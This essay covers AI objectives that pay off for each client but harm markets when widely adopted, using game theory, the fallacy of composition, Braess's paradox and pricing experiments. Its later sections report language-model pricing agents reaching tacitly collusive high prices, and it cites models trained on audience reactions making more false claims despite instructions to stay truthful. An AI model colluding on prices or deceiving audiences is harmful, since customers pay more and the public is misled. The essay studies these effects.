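# AI objectives that pay for each client but do harm when many clients adopt them

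## How an objective can serve each client and harm the whole

Companies that build AI models, or software on top of them, often sell the same product to competing businesses. Suppose one company sells a tool that bids for online advertising space, and every shop in a town buys it. Each shop instructs the tool to win more ad auctions. A shop would probably gain customers if it had the tool and its rivals did not. Once all the shops have it, the tools bid against one another for the same few ad slots, which raises the price of the slots without bringing more shoppers to the town. This raises the question of whether the company should judge the instruction by what it does for one shop or by what happens when all the shops use it.

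According to *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), bidders commonly rely on bidding tools, such as Google's Smart Bidding, that the auctioneer or a third party provides.

The company that sells the tool is a *provider*, which supplies the AI model or the software built on it. The shops are its *clients*, businesses that use the system for their own purposes. The *objective* is what the system maximises for a client, such as auction wins here, or profit or watch time elsewhere. An *outsider* is anyone else affected by the clients' choices, including the shops' customers and the website that sells the ad space.

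When a shop bids up the price of a slot, the shop next door also pays more, though it had no say. Economists call a cost that falls on someone who did not choose it an *externality*. Helbling (2010) writes in *What Are Externalities?* that such effects are sometimes tiny but can become a problem when they are large, and that externalities are among the main reasons governments intervene in an economy.

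In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of AI alignment that correspond to the two ways of judging the tool. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever that does to other people. It has *social alignment* when its goals fit those of society, counting everyone it affects. In their example, a man builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system is directly aligned because it does what he wants, but it is not socially aligned.

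### Two shops and one table

A smaller version of the town has only two shops, A and B. Each can spend modestly or heavily on advertising. The numbers below are their profits after advertising costs.

| | B spends modestly | B spends heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends modestly** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| **A spends heavily** | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

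If B spends modestly, A earns 5 by doing the same and 7 by spending heavily. If B spends heavily, A earns 1 by spending modestly and 3 by spending heavily. Heavy spending leaves A better off by 2 in either case, and B faces the same numbers. So both spend heavily and earn 3 each, although they would earn 5 each if both spent modestly. Neither shop gains by cutting back alone, because its earnings would drop from 3 to 1. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice.

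Game theorists call this table the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its modern history usually begins with Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. The dilemma arises whenever a player earns most by spending heavily while the other holds back, less when both hold back, less still when both spend heavily, and least by holding back alone. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so a bidding tool can arrive at heavy spending without seeing a rival's accounts or predicting what the rival will do.

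The table also shows the size of the externality. A shop that switches to heavy spending raises its own profit by 2 and reduces its rival's by 4, whatever the rival is doing. A provider that tests its tool on one client at a time will correctly measure the gain of 2. Suppose it sells to A first. A's profit rises from 5 to 7, while B's falls from 5 to 1. When B then buys the tool, its profit rises from 1 to 3, and A's falls from 7 to 3. The provider can truthfully report that each client gained 2 by adopting the tool, but both now earn 2 less than they did before it existed.

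The dilemma also arises with more than two bidders. *Bidding Machine* (2018), a paper on display advertising, models *n* advertisers that have fixed budgets and all use the same optimal bidding strategy. Each advertiser spends its whole budget to win 1/*n* of the auctions.

None of this yet shows harm to the whole, because the table covers only the shops. Their combined profit falls from 10 to 6, but some or all of the missing 4 goes to the company that sells the ad space. If the shops were instead choosing whether to cut prices, the numbers could be exactly the same, but customers would pay less, as in ordinary competition. Korinek and Balwit likewise allow that a firm's AI system may impose large losses on a competitor and still count as socially aligned, provided that consumers benefit and the firm obeys the law. Even in Tucker's story, the public may welcome two confessions. The *market-wide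 effect* of an objective is its total effect on clients and outsiders as more clients adopt it.

For advertising, the total could well be worse than the table suggests, because competition for ads may also raise the prices customers pay. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models sellers on an online marketplace who set prices and bid for the top position. Their equilibrium prices are never lower than they would be without the bidding, and they rise with the fraction of shoppers who consider only the first listing.

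Real shops also compete more than once. John Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher that a game with no known last round has other equilibria. For example, each shop can spend modestly as long as its rival does, and switch permanently to heavy spending after the first breach. If δ is the probability of another round, restraint is worth 5/(1 − δ) in total, and a breach is worth 7 now plus 3δ/(1 − δ) afterwards. Restraint is therefore worth more whenever δ is above one half. So two shops that expect to compete for years might settle at 5 each without communicating, though this is harder with fifty shops and no easy way to see who is overspending. Restraint in ad spending does customers little harm, but restraint in price cutting keeps prices high.

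A third party can also change the payoffs. If the town charges 3 to any shop that spends heavily, a shop whose rival spends modestly gets 4 from heavy spending and 5 from modest spending. If the rival spends heavily, it gets 0 and 1. Both shops therefore spend modestly and earn 5, and nobody pays the charge. *Mechanism design* is the field concerned with choosing a market's rules so that self-interested choices lead to a good overall result. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) gave Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson the prize in economics for work in this field. Choosing the rules is harder than a table with known payoffs suggests, because the people who hold the relevant information may use it to further their own interests. Still, the bad outcome follows from particular payoffs and not from competition as such. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the same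 caveat about the race among AI developers, where liability, coordination and the rewards of a reliable product can all change the result.

### Three patterns of harm

Objectives can go wrong across a market in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**Clients harm one another.** For example, every shop buys more advertising, but none ends up with more customers. The harm falls on the provider's own clients, so they would have reason to welcome a rule that bound them all. The provider may not welcome it, especially if it also runs the ad auction and earns more as bids rise.

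An objective can benefit every client while harming people who are not clients. Sellers whose software maximises profit may all settle on higher prices, which their customers then pay. No seller has reason to complain, so a provider that listens only to its clients will hear that the software works well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the general problem as a market failure, because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and companies may then have too little incentive to prevent them. The problem is hardest to correct when the harm is spread thinly or is difficult to trace to its source, and an extra few cents on each of a million purchases would be both.

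**Clients make the same mistake at the same time.** If most lenders in a country score applicants with one model, and its predictions are wrong in a downturn, those lenders will all make similar bad loans.

This last pattern can occur without a downturn. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, errors included, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the remaining applicants independently. Under two fairly mild conditions on how rankings go wrong, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always some algorithm, more accurate than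 the humans, that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, but that leaves both worse off on average than if they had kept their evaluators. The incentives are the same as in the two-shop table, although here the product really is better. The loss disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough.

How much this matters is open to argument. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured the worst case in a more general version of the hiring model. The *price of anarchy* is the best total outcome that any set of choices could produce, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the two-shop table it is 10/6, or about 1.7. In the hiring model it never exceeds 2, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This limits the loss, but only to half of the best possible total. The limit assumes that the advice is more likely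 to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that assumption, the ratio can grow without bound. The total also counts only what the firms get from their hires and leaves out any effect on applicants.

The common fear for applicants is that anyone a shared algorithm scores poorly will be rejected by every firm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this fear is mostly misplaced. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, and the runner-up at one firm may well be the first choice of the next. They accept that a single algorithm loses the benefit of many independent judgements. Combining many algorithms into one could recover that benefit, but they doubt this is practical. A shared provider is therefore a reason to look for correlated errors, but does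 not by itself prove harm.

The patterns can also occur together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents all adopted the same tactic of checking for an opening many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents were crowding one another out, as the shops do, and all at once because they were so alike. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its Claude models.

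### Harm without misuse or malfunction

People who write about the dangers of AI have often divided them into misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad end, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. The town's advertising race is neither, because no shopkeeper means any harm and the tool competently carries out a clear instruction.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed structural risk as a category alongside misuse and accidents. Their example is the European railways before 1914. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war even though the trains ran as their builders intended. Changing the conduct of one person, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, could prevent much of the harm from misuse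 or accidents, but it often does little to reduce a structural risk. In the case of the two shops, if A alone is persuaded to spend modestly, A earns 1 and B earns 7, so A has a strong reason to return to its earlier spending.

Making each system faithful to its client will therefore not be enough. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned can form a harmful collective. The experiments he cites only partly support this because, as he concedes, none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The two-shop table avoids that gap by assuming flawless tools, and it still ends at 3 and 3. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents and should study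 it at the level of the group. Großmann also cautions that a harmful outcome does not by itself show that any system was misaligned. Finding the town's shops poorer and their ad bills higher, for example, would not be grounds for calling the tool defective.

Competition can also produce defective systems, which are a separate problem. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models generally got better at winning over their audiences, but in most of the tests they also made more false or harmful statements, even when instructed to stay truthful. The public is harmed, as in the second pattern, but a provider can find a false product claim by examining one client's output. The same check would find no fault in the advertising race, because each client's tool works as intended.

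## The fallacy of composition

A provider that checks its clients one at a time, and finds a gain at every one, may conclude that they have gained as a group. If a hundred shops use the bidding tool, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Winning more ad auctions makes shop 1 better off.
2. Winning more ad auctions makes shop 2 better off.
3. The same holds for shops 3 to 100.
4. Therefore, winning more ad auctions makes the hundred shops better off together.

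Philosophers call an inference from the members of a group to the group an argument of composition. Some of these arguments are good. Finocchiaro (2016), in *Economic Reasoning and Fallacy of Composition*, gives the example that a car has weight because all its parts have weight. The *fallacy of composition* is a common kind of argument from parts to whole that seems correct but is not. Economists often warn against it, and Finocchiaro thinks many of them are echoing Paul Samuelson, whose bestselling textbook described it as taking what is true of a part to be true of the whole "on that account alone". The qualification is needed because the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

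In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue that a property can be safely transferred from parts to whole only if it involves no comparison and does not depend on how the parts fit together. A heap of green peas is green, but a heap of small peas may not be small, because "small" is a comparison. Edible ingredients may not make an edible meal, because that depends on how they are cooked. For the shops, being "better off" meets neither condition, because a shop gains by being easier to find than the shop next door, and the size of the gain depends on what the other shops do.

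Line 4 does not follow from the first three lines, which can all be true. Each of those lines compares a shop that has the tool with the same shop without it, while the other 99 stay as they are. Line 4 compares a town where every shop has the tool with a town where none does, and the first three lines give no information about that comparison. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) quotes a textbook that describes the mistake as "treating a distributed characteristic as if it were collective".

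Adding up the gains one shop at a time does not fix the argument, because each adoption also harms the other shops, as in the two-shop table.

### Thrift and competition

The best-known example in economics is the *paradox of thrift*, which John Maynard Keynes popularised in the 1930s, though others had stated it long before. A household that spends less saves more, because its income hardly changes. But one household's spending is another's income. If every household cuts back, incomes fall, and the households may save no more than before.

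Suppose households spend 80% of their income and businesses invest a fixed 100. Total income is household spending plus investment, so it settles at 500, of which households spend 400 and save 100. If every household then saves 25% of its income instead of 20%, total income falls by a fifth to 400, of which households spend 300 and still save 100.

Critics dispute the assumption that investment stays at 100. Extra saving might lower interest rates and lead businesses to invest more, and a country that spends less at home might sell more abroad. Friedrich Hayek criticised an earlier version of the paradox in 1929, and economists of his school hold that the extra saving pays for new capital, which makes production cheaper. These objections may well refute the paradox in some conditions, but they do not justify generalising from one household to all of them. The dispute is over what happens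 when everybody saves, and observing one household cannot settle that.

The German economist Wolfgang Stützel coined the term *paradox of competition* for cases in which a step that helps one business leaves them all worse off once its competitors copy it. If people buy a steady amount of detergent and all its makers advertise, the makers lose profit. Longer opening hours can work the same way. The first shop to stay open two hours later picks up customers from the shops that have closed, but once they all stay open, the customers spread out again and every shop has a larger wage bill.

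Stützel separated statements that hold for any one participant from statements that hold for all of them together. Any single country can reach an export surplus by exporting more or importing less, but all countries together cannot, because the world's exports equal the world's imports. That limit is arithmetic, whereas the detergent example depends on an assumption about demand, since all the makers might gain if the advertising persuaded people to wash their clothes more often.

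### From one client to all of them

The *adoption share*, written *s*, is the fraction of competing clients that adopt the objective. Suppose each client earns 12 − 5*s* if it adopts the objective and 10 − 5*s* if it does not. The average over all clients is *s*(12 − 5*s*) + (1 − *s*)(10 − 5*s*), which simplifies to 10 − 3*s*.

| Adoption share | An adopter earns | A non-adopter earns | Average |
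|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 11.95 | 9.95 | 9.97 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 7 | – | 7 |

An adopter earns 2 more than a non-adopter at every share, so every client has a reason to adopt and keep using the tool. Full adoption is the Nash equilibrium, and it leaves everyone with 7, down from 10 before the tool existed. The decline is easy to miss at first because adopters earn more than 10 until the share reaches 0.4, and a provider could use their honest testimonials to promote the tool.

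Suppose there are a hundred clients and the provider runs a pilot with one. That client's earnings rise from 10 to 11.95, while those of the other 99 each fall from 10 to 9.95. Comparing the pilot client with the others would put its gain at 2, slightly more than the actual 1.95. Each of the others has lost half of one per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in trade. Together they have lost 4.95, more than twice what the pilot client gained, so the combined earnings of the hundred have fallen from 1,000 to 997.

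Running more pilots does not help, because even the last client to adopt gains 1.95, going from 5.05 to 7. Over the whole rollout, each client gains 1.95 from its own switch and loses 0.05 from each of the other 99 switches, so it ends with a net loss of 3 even though its own trial succeeded.

More generally, let *g* be an adopter's advantage over a non-adopter, and let *c* be the amount each client loses from full adoption. The average is then 10 + (*g* − *c*)*s*. Clients want to adopt if *g* is above zero, but they end up worse off if *c* is larger than *g*. Here *g* is 2 and *c* is 5. If *c* were only 1, clients would still harm one another, but each would end up with 11. Showing that an externality exists is therefore not enough to show that adoption leaves clients worse off.

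Real payoffs need not change linearly with the share of clients that adopt. The economist Roy Harrod remarked that a million lies may destroy far more than a million times the confidence that one lie destroys. If harm builds up in that way, a small pilot will reveal even less of it. The test is still whether a client gains by adopting, whatever share of clients has already adopted, and whether clients earn less when all have adopted than when none had.

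### The opposite error

It is just as easy to go wrong in the other direction. A critic might show that an objective does harm when every client pursues it, and conclude that each client acts wrongly in pursuing it. This is the familiar question "what if everyone did that?", which the American philosopher Marcus Singer turned into a formal argument in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961). Kerber (1978), in *Verallgemeinerung in der Ethik*, sets out its steps:

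1. If one person's doing something would have undesirable consequences, that person ought not to do it.
2. If everyone's doing it would have undesirable consequences, not everyone ought to do it.
3. If not everyone ought to do it, then no one ought to, unless they have a special reason.

Kerber does not dispute the first two steps. The third does not follow by logic alone, since "not everyone should" is compatible with "some people should." Singer supports it with a principle of fairness, that what is right for one person must be right for anyone in similar circumstances, so a shop is not exempt merely because it is that particular shop.

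The standard objection is that if everyone became a doctor, nobody would farm and people would starve, yet there is nothing wrong with becoming a doctor. Ewing (1953), in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?*, makes the same point about any worthwhile specialised career. Singer answered by excluding any act where the result would be equally undesirable if *nobody* did it. A world without doctors would also be dreadful, so his argument does not apply to becoming one. He also excluded arbitrarily narrow descriptions of an act, such as eating in one restaurant at one particular time. Not everyone can do that, but this is no reason for a diner to stay away.

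With these exclusions, whether Singer's argument applies depends a good deal on how the critic describes the act. "Advertising" is exempt, like medicine, because shoppers might never hear of a new shop if no shop advertised. "Outbidding the neighbours for the same shoppers" is harder to exempt, because nobody would miss it if every shop stopped.

Ewing's own solution seems more useful, because he examines the reason a person gives. Suppose a man refuses to pay income tax because, he says, the government will never notice the loss of his small share. Nearly every taxpayer could say the same, so if the reason excused him it would excuse them all, and the government would have no money. A man who asks to pay less because he has ten children to support has a reason that few others share. In the case of the shops, any of them could say "we would take customers from our neighbours", but only a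 new shop could say "we opened last week and nobody knows we are here".

In *What If Everyone Did That?*, Salomon (2025) thinks the question in his title exposes only one kind of fault, which is making an exception of oneself. He discusses two cases from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. A farmer who wants to become a dentist can fairly reply that not everyone will give up farming. Someone about to cut across a newly seeded lawn can give the same kind of reply, but it is much weaker. Salomon thinks this is because plenty of people may be happy to farm, whereas everyone would like to take the shortcut and the others stay off the grass out of fairness. If most of the farmers also longed to leave, he thinks it would be unfair for one of them to go.

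Competing shops are more like the walkers than the contented farmers, because they all want more customers. But on Salomon's account, a person acts unfairly by relying on other people's restraint, and he does not apply this charge to someone who drives a gas-guzzling car where nobody else has cut back. By the same reasoning, the first shop to spend heavily takes advantage of the others, but the hundredth does not. The charge of unfairness is therefore weakest when the most shops are spending heavily and the losses are greatest. Even where the charge holds, other considerations can outweigh it. Salomon is unsure whether it is permissible for a fisher to be the only one using a big net if the fisher spends the extra income on the community. Philosophers also disagree about whether a contribution too small to notice can matter morally.

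The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on consequentialism, suggests that a better question is what would happen if everyone were *permitted* to do it. The human race would die out if nobody had children, but it survives when people are free not to have them, because enough people want children. Similarly, letting everyone study medicine does not leave the farms without workers, because people have different tastes and a glut of doctors would make farming pay better. In the market of a hundred clients, however, everyone would adopt if permitted, because adopting pays whatever share of the clients has already adopted.

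Suppose instead that an adopter earned 12 − 25*s*, where *s* is the share of clients that adopt, while a non-adopter still earned 10 − 5*s*. Adoption would stop at a share of one tenth, where adopting no longer pays more than not adopting. Every client would then earn 9.5, down from 10 before anyone adopted. A critic who assumed universal adoption would expect each client to lose 13, and so would predict a fall of 23 instead of 0.5.

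### Price cuts, shortcuts and waste

Price cutting can cost sellers as much as an advertising race does, but their customers pay less. Suppose it lowers the hundred clients' average profit from 10 to 7. If customers save 4 for every 3 the sellers lose, customers and sellers together gain 1 per seller. Customers normally gain more than sellers lose, provided the price still covers the cost, because the lower price also lets people buy the product who could not afford it before.

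Even stock examples of the fallacy can leave out some of the people affected. Finocchiaro quotes Maurice Archer, who wrote in a 1973 textbook that one farmer may be better off by producing more, while farmers as a whole may be worse off if they all do. That is correct about farmers, but the people who buy the food would probably be better off. Anyone who accuses a provider of the fallacy should first say which group is supposed to have gained.

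The harm is harder to excuse in route-finding, because every driver can end up worse off. In Braess's paradox, adding a road to a network makes journeys slower once drivers have changed their routes in response. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares the paradox to the prisoner's dilemma and notes that researchers have found it relevant to internet traffic and power grids as well as city streets.

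*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives an example with two routes between two towns. Either route costs a lone traveller 61, in time or tolls. When six travellers split evenly between the routes, the cost is 83 each. A new road between the two routes cuts the lone traveller's cost to 31. These figures fit a network in which each route has a short road, which costs 10 times the number of people on it, and a long road, which costs 50 plus that number. The new road costs 10 plus the number of people on it, and lets a traveller take both short roads and skip the long ones.

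With six travellers on the network, one of them switches to the new road and lowers his cost from 83 to 81. But he now also uses the other route's short road, which raises the cost for the three people on that route from 83 to 93. One of them then switches to the new road as well, lowering her cost to 92. All six now have a cost of 92, and none of them can lower it by changing route alone. Both switches were sensible, but everyone's cost is 9 higher than it was without the new road.

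A navigation app that finds the quickest route for each user would not prevent this. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, modelled drivers who used traffic information like that in navigation apps, and found that the paradox can still occur. Their result does not show how common it is on real roads. In the six-traveller example, an app could keep everyone's travel time at 83 by hiding the new road, but a rival app that showed the road could then cut its first user's time from 83 to 81.

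Many popular objectives don't cause this harm. If a bakery uses software to throw away less bread, it saves the same amount of flour whether or not other bakeries do the same. In the notation above, *g* is 2 and *c* is 0, so average earnings rise from 10 to 12. Competition may later force the bakeries to pass some of the saving on to their customers. The flour mill loses sales, but the town gets the same bread from less flour.

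A broad objective such as "maximise profit" could lead a bakery's system to waste less bread, undercut the bakery across the road or outbid it for ads, and each would affect the market as a whole differently. A provider therefore cannot judge such an objective without knowing how clients in that market make their money.

### When the charge sticks

It is invalid to infer that an objective will benefit all clients together because it benefits each one, even for the bakeries, where the conclusion happens to be true. A critic needs three facts to show that the conclusion is false and that the objective will do harm.

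The clients' payoffs must depend on how many of them adopt the objective. A pilot with one client in a hundred can hardly show this, because it barely changes the share of clients that have adopted it. Showing it requires comparing results at different shares.

The total for everyone affected must also fall. Lower profits for the clients are not enough if their customers gain more than the clients lose.

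Finally, adoption must spread, so the advantage has to last as rivals copy it, and the rivals must be able to get the tool. If a provider sells to only one shop in each town, the harm from universal adoption may never occur. The provider can often judge this because its sales records show how many competitors in a market have already bought the tool.

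## Pricing: sellers gain and customers pay

Price cutting can trap two shops just as an advertising race can, except that their customers pay less. The temptation to undercut keeps prices low, so customers are harmed when sellers stop undercutting each other.

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with two widget merchants who discuss raising their prices together, then drop the plan because it is illegal. *Tacit collusion* would get them the higher price without any communication or agreement. A price is *supracompetitive* if it is above the one-shot Nash equilibrium price, which is what sellers would charge if they competed only once.

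### A market with four sellers

Most experiments on pricing software use a standard model of demand called the logit model. Emilio Calvano and colleagues set it up for two sellers in 2020, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended it to four. If seller *i* charges *pᵢ*, the fraction of customers who buy from it is

*qᵢ* = exp((*a* − *pᵢ*)/μ) ÷ [Σⱼ exp((*a* − *pⱼ*)/μ) + exp(*a*₀/μ)]

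Here *a* is the quality of the product and *a*₀ is the value of buying nothing. μ measures how different the products seem to customers. If μ is small, a slightly lower price attracts a large share of customers. Lee sets *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a seller's profit is (*pᵢ* − 1)*qᵢ*.

In effect, each seller gets a score that falls as its price rises. Its share of customers is its score divided by the sum of all scores, including a fixed score of 1 for buying nothing. When every seller charges 1.33, each scores about 14.5 and serves about a quarter of the customers, and fewer than 2% buy nothing.

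That price of 1.33 is the Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, which one owner of all four sellers would choose, is 2.05. The table below shows what happens at these prices and when one seller departs from them. Customers' surplus is what the purchases are worth to customers minus what they pay. In this model it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the expression in square brackets above.

| Prices | First seller earns | Each rival earns | Customers' surplus |
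|---|---|---|---|
| All charge 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| First seller charges 2.05, rivals 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| First seller charges 1.50, rivals 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| All charge 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

A seller that raises its price alone loses nearly all its customers, and its profit drops from 0.08 to 0.02. If all four sellers charge 2.05, any one of them can cut its price to 1.50, win about two thirds of the customers and earn 0.34. So in a single round, no seller has an incentive to raise its price alone or to keep it high when the others do.

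If high prices last, each seller gains about 0.12 compared with competition, or about 0.48 for all four, while customers lose 0.66. The market as a whole loses 0.18 because almost a quarter of customers now buy nothing, though most of them would have bought at a price that still covered the cost. A provider that surveyed only these four sellers would learn that their profits had more than doubled, but not that customers had lost more than the sellers gained.

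A seller that raises its price sends customers to its rivals and increases their profits from 0.08 to 0.11, whereas a shop that joined the advertising race took money from its neighbours. The more sellers raise their prices, the more the rest gain. In the previous section, *c* measured what clients lose to one another, so it would miss the harm here, which falls entirely on outsiders.

### The patience needed to keep prices high

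The threat that could keep the two shops' advertising modest can also keep prices high. Suppose each seller charges 2.05 until anyone cuts, and 1.33 for good after that. In the two-shop example δ was the probability of another round. Here it also allows for impatience: it is the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's, known as the *discount factor*. Keeping the high price is worth 0.20/(1 − δ) in total. Cutting to 1.50 brings 0.34 once and 0.08 in every later round, which is worth 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ). The high price is worth more if

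δ ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

The undercutter's best price is about 1.60, which earns it roughly 0.355, slightly more than a cut to 1.50. This raises the required δ to about 0.56. With only two sellers, the required δ falls to about 0.39, because each seller already has a large share of the market and gains less by taking the rest.

These numbers are easy to reach. A business that changes its prices daily and expects to be open next year has a δ very close to 1, so impatience alone will seldom keep prices down. Other obstacles to high prices matter more. Sellers may be slow to notice a rival's price cut, or they may never settle on a common high price.

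If rivals need two rounds to respond to the cut to 1.50, the undercutter earns 0.34 twice, and the required δ rises from 0.54 to nearly three quarters. Software can reduce this delay. Clark and Ershov (2023) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that pricing algorithms can detect and respond to a rival's cut so quickly that cutting is hardly profitable.

The calculation shows that high prices can last among sellers who pursue only their own profit, but it does not predict that they will. Sellers with the same patience could just as well charge 1.33 forever, because no seller would gain by being the only one to change its price. Experiments are needed to find out which outcome a particular piece of software will reach.

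### Experiments with pricing software

Researchers often report their results on a scale that Calvano and colleagues introduced, the *collusion index*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. In the four-seller market, an average profit of 0.14 gives an index of about one half.

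The index can mislead when prices go above the monopoly level. If all four sellers charged 3.00, nearly everyone would stop buying, and each seller would earn only 0.03. The index would be about −0.4, which would suggest fierce competition even though customers' surplus would be close to zero. This matters in practice because some of the markets Lee ran with language models got stuck at exactly 3.00. It is safer to report prices and customers' surplus along with the index.

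Calvano and colleagues put two *Q-learning* programs into the market. A Q-learning program estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The programs had no way to communicate and learned only from their own results. As Lee recounts, they reached prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price. Economists look for this response as a sign of tacit collusion because it makes price cuts unprofitable.

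Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with language models. Their early experiments used GPT-4, now long out of date. Each model received a plain-English instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, a record of recent rounds, and its own notes from earlier rounds. Over 300 rounds, the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, though nobody had mentioned coordination. Small, apparently harmless changes to the instructions substantially altered how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the models' tendency to avoid starting a price war.

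A language model reaches such prices far faster than a Q-learner, and a business can set one up with a paragraph of text. But the business also has to decide what information to give the model and how often it will set a price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that these decisions can matter as much as the model.

Bichler and colleagues began with a market in which high prices should be especially hard to sustain. Two sellers offer identical goods, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Each unit costs 0.10, and customers will pay up to 0.36. Competition should push the price down to between 0.10 and about 0.13. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *self-play*, where copies of one system compete against each other, and compared different ways of deploying the model.

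In one setup, the model chose a price every round after receiving a full record of the last hundred rounds, including its rival's prices. Prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15% of the total gain from trade. In the other setup, the model received a summary of its own sales and profits at each price. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned probabilities to different prices, and the system used them to draw the actual prices. Prices fell almost to cost, and customers kept 95% of the gain.

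The instructions cannot explain the whole difference, because the version that ran every 50 rounds had the same profit-oriented prompt as the high-price set-up. The researchers therefore changed one feature at a time in the two-seller logit market, with five runs of each variant. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, as did replacing the full record with a summary. The complete low-price set-up cut the increase to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Individual runs varied a good deal, so these figures are imprecise, but they help identify which features matter.

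A client could easily choose between these set-ups for reasons unrelated to its customers. Calling the model every 25 rounds costs much less than calling it every round, and a seller of cheap goods might prefer it for that reason alone. A seller with bigger margins could pay for the full record and constant updates and never learn that this had made its market less competitive.

A trial with one client might not reveal the problem either. Against four conventional learning programs, the model that repriced every 25 rounds earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting. The set-up that kept prices high in self-play earned 63% against one of those programs in a single illustrative run. Both tools would look like good purchases. The large difference for customers appeared when the tool competed against a copy of itself.

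Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably keep prices down, however. When a model with the full record faced one that could not see its rival's prices, the second model's own sales showed that high prices were still attracting customers, and it followed its rival in raising prices. The market price averaged 0.26, about twice the competitive level, although this too was a single run. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found a similar effect among real petrol retailers. Price competition weakened after an antitrust settlement in which one firm lost access to detailed data on rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. Their explanation is that a firm that cannot see its rivals' prices has in effect committed itself not to match every price cut.

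### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where software that learns to set prices became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, so detailed price data is available to both researchers and the algorithms. But nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to infer which ones did from how the stations behaved.

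The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of the stations met the test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software companies were advertising their products.

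Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised stations' margins by about 15% on average. Because a station might buy the software when its margins were about to rise anyway, they went beyond comparing adopters with other stations and looked at how many of the brand's other stations had adopted it. If many had, headquarters was probably encouraging the software or helping to pay for it, which should have little to do with conditions on one particular street.

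Higher margins could simply mean that the software is good at its job. If so, a station with no nearby competitor should benefit as well, but Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations that had local rivals. The result for areas with two or three stations is more striking still. Margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. (An earlier version by Assad and her coauthors gave lower figures, which still circulate: 9% for stations with rivals and 28% where both of two stations adopted.)

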